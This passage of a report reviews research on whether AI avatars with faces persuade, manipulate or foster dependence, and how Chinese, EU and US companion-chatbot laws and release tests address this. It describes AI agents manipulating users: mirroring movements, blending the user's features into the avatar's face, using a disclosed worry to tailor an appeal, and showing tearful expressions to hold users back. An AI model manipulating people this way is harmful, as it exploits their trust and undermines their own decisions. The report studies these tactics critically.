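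Participants also gave the avatar and the chatbot identical credibility ratings, so the avatar's advantage probably didn't come from seeming more trustworthy. They spoke to the avatar but typed to the chatbot, and saying aloud that they ought to buy refills may have made them feel more committed to doing so. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and gone along with it, since they weren't really buying anything. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn point out that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the face, the voice and spoken conversation.

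The arguments also differed. An automatic classifier found language encouraging reflection in 84 percent of the chatbot's passages and 72 percent of the woman's. When half of the participants returned about two months later, only those assigned to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. Some had talked to their agent again in between, so this doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

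The whale also raises a question about fair persuasion because it was an invented witness, although the packaging figures came from real data. It spoke in the first person about changes to its Arctic home, and one participant wanted to help "her ocean". If users understand that the whale is invented, it is much like a character in a fable, and they can decide for themselves how much its story should influence them. A likeness of Thunberg could be more misleading, because users could think the real Thunberg endorses the message. The researchers told participants beforehand that she and Watson had not endorsed the avatars.

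In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk for about seven minutes either to an AI version of their older selves, presented as text, voice alone or a photorealistic avatar, or to a neutral voice agent. The older-self versions were meant to make people feel more connected to their future selves. All three did this better than the neutral agent, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

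With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the face. The format also changed what people discussed, with text users talking mostly about careers and those who heard a voice or saw an avatar reflecting more on life in general.

Other evidence suggests that any extra persuasion from a face is small or inconsistent. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual-reality study in which an embodied agent increased presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model persuaded people in both spoken and typed conversations, but only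 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they also saw a transcript.

A better test would present the same scripted arguments, some strong and some weak, through an avatar, a voice and a text display. If the face increased agreement with both kinds equally, it would be acting as a cue that persuades people regardless of the quality of the argument.

### The threshold model of social influence

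In 2002, Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a model of when a virtual figure influences people as another person would. In this model, the more strongly users believe that a human controls the figure, the less realistically it has to behave for them to respond to it socially. A crude cartoon can therefore influence someone who knows that a friend is operating it, but a figure that users know to be software has to behave very realistically to have the same effect.

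The threshold also depends on the type of response. Automatic reactions, such as returning a smile, require little realism or belief in human control, but deliberate ones, such as taking advice about a mortgage, require more. Muse's users know that it is software, so under the model its avatar would need to behave very realistically to have social influence on their serious decisions. Good arguments could still persuade them, as they do in text.

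*Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Nowak and Fox, 2018) presents Blascovich's model and the "computers are social actors" theory as two ways to understand avatars. Blascovich's model predicts that it matters whether people believe a human controls the avatar, while the other theory predicts that this belief makes little difference because people respond to social cues mindlessly.

The evidence is divided. Across 20 pooled experiments with 911 people, participants who thought a human controlled the figure reported more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, and rated the figure better, by 0.30, but their behaviour did not differ detectably. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) tested the model directly and found that belief in human control barely mattered, while more realistic behaviour changed how people evaluated and responded to the figure. Their results support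 the model's claim about realistic behaviour but not its claim about human control.

Defenders of the model can reply that the responses in such experiments were automatic, and that the threshold for automatic responses is low. They may be right, but this defence makes the model hard to refute unless researchers specify beforehand which responses count as automatic.

Results from text also weaken the case that an avatar is more persuasive when people believe a human controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites studies in which such labels reduced trust. People may therefore trust a message less and still be persuaded by it.

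### Copied movements and blended faces

A visible agent can use techniques that a text or voice agent cannot. People often copy each other's posture and gestures without noticing, and experiments have suggested that they like people who copy them. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee tested whether software could exploit this. Students in virtual-reality headsets listened to an agent present an argument while it either copied their head movements after a four-second delay or replayed those of a previous participant.

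In a study covered by The Psychologist, 69 students heard a 195-second speech from an agent that copied some of them. The researchers excluded the eight who noticed the copying. The rest found the agent more persuasive and more likeable when it copied them. They knew that the agent was artificial, which fits the idea that automatic responses are easily triggered. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), students whom the agent copied generally kept it in view, while others sometimes looked away. Copying may therefore have worked partly by holding their attention.

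Later results are weaker. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had participants take turns with avatars to describe photographs. In the first experiment, 50 people felt more rapport with avatars that copied their head and upper-body movements, but did not trust them more. They then registered their plan in advance and tested another 40 people, enough for a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the first. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. Participants also followed advice in a virtual maze no more often when it came from the copying avatars than from the others.

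These avatars were not arguing for anything, so the experiment didn't exactly repeat the 2005 persuasion test. Still, it suggests that copying is an unreliable way to gain trust. A study of people with and without schizophrenia, *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization*, also had mixed results. On one of three questions, participants reported feeling more comfortable with an agent that copied their movements, but they were not significantly more willing to meet it again.

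People can also notice the copying. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed it when the delay was one second, compared with 1 of 26 when it was three. *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) found that people were more likely to notice an agent that copied their head movements as a mirror would. People naturally mirror each other, so the most natural way to copy someone may also be the easiest to detect. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports negative social consequences when the copier moves the same side of the body instead of mirroring.

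A second technique is to change who the figure looks like. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, blended photographs of American politicians with photographs of the voters who would judge them. One study used George Bush and John Kerry, another used two candidates for governor of Florida, and a third used possible presidential candidates for 2008. The studies included more than 1,000 voters in total, according to the researchers' summary, while the researchers blended the photographs of about 600, according to a Stanford University account.

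The same account reports that resemblance swayed voters who did not know a candidate well or did not fully share the candidate's politics. None of the voters it swayed could tell that the face was a blend. This is a clear case of manipulation by the definition above, because few people would defend choosing a candidate because the candidate's face was partly their own. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* argues that the results also show that appearance has limited influence on elections, since voters with strong loyalties have other reasons for their choice.

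Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, are more sceptical. They note that only one of the experiments on voters found an overall preference for the resembling candidate, and that effects limited to particular groups did not replicate reliably. In their own experiment, 58 students decided whether to invest money with partners, some of whose faces had been blended with 40 percent of the student's own. Independent judges thought the students and these blends looked more closely related than real parents and children did. But the students did not like the resembling partners more than the others, or cooperate with them more.

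In an earlier version of the same game, people cooperated more with smiling faces than with angry ones. A designer might therefore win more cooperation by making an avatar smile than by secretly giving it some of the user's features.

*Artificial Social Influence* tested a much cruder kind of similarity, shared gender. It randomly assigned people in virtual reality to a ChatGPT-run health coach of their own or the other gender. Each person talked with the coach to get acquainted and then had a health consultation. People whose coach was of the other gender rated some aspects of the interaction more favourably, the opposite of what a simple preference for similar people would predict. The ratings don't show whose advice people would have followed.

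People may also like an agent more without relying on it more. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024), 46 students interacted with the same virtual man, who had either an outgoing or a reserved personality. They liked the outgoing version more but didn't ask it for help more often during a quiz.

*Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* concerns virtual rooms in which a speaker's avatar can appear to look directly at every listener at once, which is impossible in person. This matters more for a lecture or a political rally than for a personal agent, which usually faces only one person.

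### From a private worry to a tailored appeal

Suppose a man tells an avatar that he is afraid of losing his job. A camera records him tensing when he mentions his mortgage. The avatar has been recommending an online course in general terms, and now describes it as a way to protect his family. Its face looks concerned, and its features become slightly more like his. The avatar would be using what he disclosed to influence him, but researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

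| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The user reveals a worry | People confide in software, though often less when it has a face | Shown |
| The camera reveals how he feels | Faces and movements carry some emotional information, but a useful reading of one person in mid-conversation is harder | Partly shown |
| A tailored appeal persuades him more | Psychologically tailored messages can outperform generic ones, according to research that Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite | Shown for some messages |
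| The agent's face adapts to him | Early successes with copying and blending, followed by null results | Disputed |
| The combination changes his decision | The experiments above do not test the steps together | Inferred |

The camera may be the least useful part of an avatar system for tailoring a persuasive appeal. *Nonverbal synchrony in virtual reality* describes research in which female students who turned their heads from side to side in a virtual classroom also reported more social anxiety. But an association across a group is a poor guide to how one man feels about his mortgage. He might tense up because his chair is uncomfortable, for example. And if he has already told the agent what frightens him, the software can tailor its appeal from his words alone.

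If a face makes people less willing to admit embarrassing things, it could also make it harder for an AI to find out what worries them. But in an app that offers both text and an avatar, a user could type about a worry at night and hear a recommendation based on it from the avatar the next day. An experiment could test this by having people type about a real concern, then randomly assigning them to hear a tailored or a general recommendation from an avatar or from a voice alone.

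Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people rarely noticed when an AI was manipulating them in conversation. A well-timed warning made them less likely to comply.

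## What laws and product tests can do about humanlike interfaces

Lawmakers rely heavily on warnings too, and nearly every recent law on AI companions requires providers to tell users they are talking to software. They can also regulate how an agent looks, what it says and does, or the relationship it forms with users. In the past two years they have written many rules about conduct and relationships but very few about faces.

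### What the laws cover

China's measures on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction. The interaction can be through text, images, sound or video, so providers of text-only companions have the same duties as providers of virtual humans.

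Most of those duties concern conduct and relationships. Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners.

A separate Chinese draft does regulate appearance. It covers "digital humans", which *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) describes as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour. Digital Policy Alert reports that providers would have to display a prominent "digital human" label beside the figure throughout the service. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the regulator has yet to adopt the draft. A talking cartoon like Muse's Jolly behaves somewhat like a human but doesn't look like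 one, so it might not need the label.

The European Union has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service note, but parts of its AI Act apply to them. Article 5 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. The consumer organisation BEUC thinks this ban gives companion users little protection. Its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues that it is unclear which practices the ban covers, and that the "significant harm" test often leaves out psychological harm.

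Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. An avatar's appearance can therefore affect whether this duty applies, since a cartoon may make it obvious that the speaker is software while a photorealistic face may not.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026 and not yet law, would go further for minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would apply to both companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety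 requires it.

In the United States, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. California's, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot largely by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its duties mainly concern conduct. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, follow a protocol when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

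*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require an AI notice and a crisis protocol, and that ten place extra duties on providers whose users are minors. Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain relationships. A face could count as a humanlike feature, so adding an avatar might bring a chatbot under a law that would not otherwise apply.

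New York added a second law on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill about minors that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and output suggesting the agent has a personal relationship with the user.

The list doesn't mention avatars but may still restrict them. One feature it classes as unsafe is output suggesting that the agent is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. Jolly is a fictional character, and if it looks sad when a child says goodbye, the video suggests that it feels sad. Read literally, the law could be broken by a facial expression alone, though a court might read it more narrowly.

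### One assistant under seven sets of rules

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that appears on screen as a realistic woman beside their calendars. It books trains and checks invoices. It also remembers that one employee's father is in hospital, asks about him every morning and looks concerned when the news is bad.

| Rules | Status | Main target | Does the office assistant fall under them? |
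|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on humanlike services | In force | Conduct and relationship | Probably, if the personal chat counts as continuous |
| China's draft on digital humans | Consultation closed | Appearance | Yes, if adopted |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | In force | Conduct | Yes |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Relationship | Only if minors can use it |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Conduct, with coverage based on relationship | Probably not, unless staff also use it for company |
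| The other eleven state companion laws | Two in force, nine from 2027 | Mostly conduct | Usually not, because most exempt business uses |
| New York's S. 9051-B | In force from January 2027 | Conduct and relationship | No, but a consumer version would |

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says the Chinese measures exclude task-oriented applications such as work assistance. But Article 2 excludes work assistants only if they don't involve continuous emotional interaction. Booking an employee's trains doesn't involve such interaction, but asking about her sick father every morning might. The measures don't specify how much personal conversation counts as continuous, and *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises them for defining key concepts poorly. A cautious provider could have the assistant reply kindly when the employee mentions her father but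 never raise the subject itself.

In the EU, a workplace assistant's concerned look may raise more legal problems than its questions. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The assistant can look concerned when an employee says that her father's health has worsened, but it can't use the camera to work out that she is upset.

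New York's law depends more on who provides the assistant. It exempts systems that a business uses internally or for employee productivity, whatever subjects they discuss. A version sold to individuals for the same tasks would be exempt only if it could not respond on other subjects, and this one can. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ban also protects anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. The provider would have to check the age of every customer in the state or remove the morning questions for anyone it hadn't checked. The woman could still use the assistant as before at work, but she might have to prove her age to use it at home.

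Penalties also vary. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. China's largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the Chinese measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

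### What an AI notice can and cannot do

An AI notice prevents users from mistaking the software for a person. This mistake is sometimes dangerous, because a patient who thinks they are talking to a nurse may wait for help that nobody is sending.

The notice may not protect the patient's privacy, and it could make her less careful. In the 2014 experiment, people were less afraid of being judged by Ellie when they believed she was automated, so a reminder that no human is present might lead some users to reveal more. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test a legal notice. Other studies of what people believe about their listener had mixed results.

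Experiments on related notices suggest that wording and timing matter. Liao and Sundar's warning icon and the AI labels on persuasive messages did little on their own, but people complied less when they were warned about the agent's manipulation as it was happening. By contrast, a user who already knows that Muse is software learns nothing from another reminder.

Timed reminders also miss most users. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, people with the engaging voice used it for about six minutes a day, so they would have needed almost three weeks to accumulate two hours. The reminder may help some very heavy users, but anyone can reveal a secret long before it appears. China also requires a pop-up notice when a user shows signs of dependence, which could reach people sooner if providers can recognise those signs.

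To decide whether to confide in an agent, a user needs to know who can read or hear the conversation. A provider could test whether notices help users understand this by randomly assigning avatar users to three groups. One would see no reminder, another would see "This is an AI", and the third would also learn that the company stores the conversation and that its staff may read it. Researchers would compare what people disclosed and whether they could afterwards name who had access. This would show whether "This is an AI" increases disclosure without improving users' understanding of who has access.

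### Keeping disclosures confidential

Article 16 of China's measures requires providers to secure conversation data, let users copy and delete it, and get their consent before giving it to third parties, unless the law provides otherwise. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. These rules presumably cover an avatar's camera recordings as well as its chat history, though the measures don't mention recordings of faces.

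The General Data Protection Regulation gives European users rights over their personal data. BEUC argues that these rights are hard to apply to language models and AI companions, partly because of how companies train the models.

The memory limits in the New York law and the KIDS Act serve a different purpose from privacy rules, though they resemble them. In New York, an agent talking to a minor can't use personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. The provision doesn't require the company to delete that information, so an agent could seem to have forgotten a teenager's secret while the company still had it on file.

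Complete confidentiality would also conflict with other safety rules. In China, a provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears to be at risk of suicide. All twelve American companion laws require providers to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help. To comply, companies have to monitor conversations, at least with software. Users who confide in an avatar because they think nobody is listening may therefore be mistaken. A company should explain the exceptions to confidentiality before the conversation becomes personal, as a therapist would.

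China also prohibits output that draws out private or personal information. Taken literally, this would ban an interviewer like Ellie, whose prompts encourage people to say more about their symptoms. Regulators probably don't intend that, since the measures allow for health services that also follow the health authorities' rules. But under the provision, the way an agent asks questions can be a privacy risk even if the company stores the answers securely.

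### A test before release

Several laws already require providers to assess risks, and regulators could use these requirements to get better evidence about faces. China requires a safety assessment when a company launches a humanlike service or adds humanlike features to an existing one. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The SAFE KIDS Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments before launch, before major updates and every year, according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026).

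An assessment can satisfy such a rule without showing how the face affects users. Under Article 23 of the Chinese measures, providers must examine matters such as crisis handling, complaints, and users' ages and hours of use. Long hours might be a sign of attachment, but they don't show whether people would have used the service as much if it had no face.

A better release test would randomly assign new users to a version with a face and voice, one with the same voice but no face, or one with only text, and follow them for four weeks. All three versions would have the same model, instructions and delays. The testers would script the advice on a set of tasks and leave the rest of the conversation unscripted. The table lists what they would measure.

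| Effect | Test | What a transcript leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Plant harmless errors among correct recommendations | What the user did after the conversation |
| Disclosure | Ask every group the same sensitive questions | Facts the user decided not to mention |
| Attachment | Record use for four weeks, then withdraw the agent for a week | Distress at losing it, and time with other people |
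| Pressure to stay | Record the avatar's face and voice when users try to leave | Expression, gaze and tone |

For the office assistant, one planted error might be a recommendation to pay an invoice that the company has already paid. The test would use a practice account so that no money moves. The testers would score people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. They would measure sensitive disclosure by comparing the groups' answers, since random assignment should give each group about the same amount to hide. Coders who didn't know which version a person had used could count the admissions, and the company could then delete the recordings.

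With about 400 people in each group and one planted error per person, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40 to 50 percent, and the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in attachment. It would need about 1,200 people in total, or 1,500 to allow for a fifth dropping out. The four-week trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues were on a similar scale, so a test of this size is realistic for a company like Meta, though perhaps not for a start-up.

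A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough to approve the avatar. Even if over-reliance were 40 percent with and without the face, a test of this size could rule out only increases larger than about 7 percentage points. The company should therefore state beforehand the largest increase it would accept, and run a test large enough to rule out anything greater. It should also publish the avatar's benefits, because a regulator might accept slightly more attachment to an agent that helps people take their medication.

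Four weeks may be too short to reveal some harms. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for dependency that emerges only over time. Providers can partly address this by continuing the comparison after release. A company that introduces avatars gradually can choose at random which users get them first and follow both groups for months. Testing children would be harder to justify, since experimenters would be exposing them to features they suspect are harmful. Experimenters could start with adults, then run shorter and more closely supervised tests with teenagers whose parents agree.

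A reviewer who read only the transcripts would miss much of what makes an avatar different. If the agent asks "Are you going already?" when a user tries to leave, the text is a mild question, but on screen the avatar's face might fall and its eyes fill with tears. Article 19 of China's measures bars providers from obstructing a user's exit by prolonging the conversation, and a transcript alone would not show whether the avatar was doing that. It also would not show that an avatar was copying the user's head movements or had taken on some of the user's features.

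### The case against regulating design

Opponents argue that design rules remove useful features along with harmful ones. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants and office software, even though none of these cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A later version exempted workplace tools. It also exempted customer service and some single-purpose tools if they can't discuss anything else.

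The rules may still cause problems for AI tutors. The New York list prohibits output implying that an agent has a professional relationship with a minor or a position of authority, which is close to what a tutor has. It also prohibits flattery without defining it, so a company would have to decide how much encouragement is safe. The memory rule could also make a maths tutor worse, because the tutor could probably remember the next day that a pupil confuses numerators and denominators, but might not be allowed to remember that fractions make him panic.

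There is some evidence that the memory rule would do more harm than good. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, although the participants were adults and children may respond differently. Roeingh adds that memory can protect a child, for example if the child mentioned suicide to the chatbot the evening before. The KIDS Act would make an exception for safety, but New York's memory rule contains no exception, although the new law keeps the state's existing requirement for a crisis protocol.

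The law's supporters think the danger to children justifies some lost convenience. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes one of the law's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who cited the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. His case is a strong argument for rules about self-harm and secrecy but, because ChatGPT has no face, a weaker one for restricting avatars.

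Vague wording is a more general problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". Roeingh has the same worry about the word "dependency" in the KIDS Act. A child who returns to an AI companion every day for comfort may depend on it or just like it, and a design that is harmless for a 17-year-old could harm a 10-year-old.

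Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by issuing more detailed rules. New York's law lets the attorney general do so, and Colorado's attorney general proposed some in August 2026. Researchers can already measure emotional dependence, but regulators still have to choose a limit. No statute specifies, for example, whether the extra sadness that relationship-seeking models caused in the British trial would be too much. A randomised release test would at least let a regulator limit how much a feature *increases* dependence without having to decide which children are dependent.

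Companies also complain, with some reason, that the rules are inconsistent. Connecticut prohibits offering a chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, while most other states require reasonable measures to prevent them. Washington doesn't let a chatbot claim to be human to anyone, whereas several states prohibit this only with minors. A company might apply the strictest rule everywhere or withdraw features. Xinhua reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before China's measures took effect, but the report doesn't establish that the measures were the reason.

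State lawmakers can answer that Congress has done little, so without a patchwork of state laws there would so far have been no rules at all. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes the law dean Chen Liang, who thinks the Chinese measures will push companies away from maximum immersion and towards healthier interaction with clear limits. That may happen, but a company could also comply by adding pop-ups and leaving the product just as immersive.

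Gluck expects other states to look to New York and California as models. New York's list of banned features works best for conduct that is harmful with or without a face, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets. California's assessments and audits are more promising for regulating the avatar itself, because the effects of a face vary so much between products and uses. Auditors would need to see the avatar in use, not just read transcripts, and compare it with a version that has no face.
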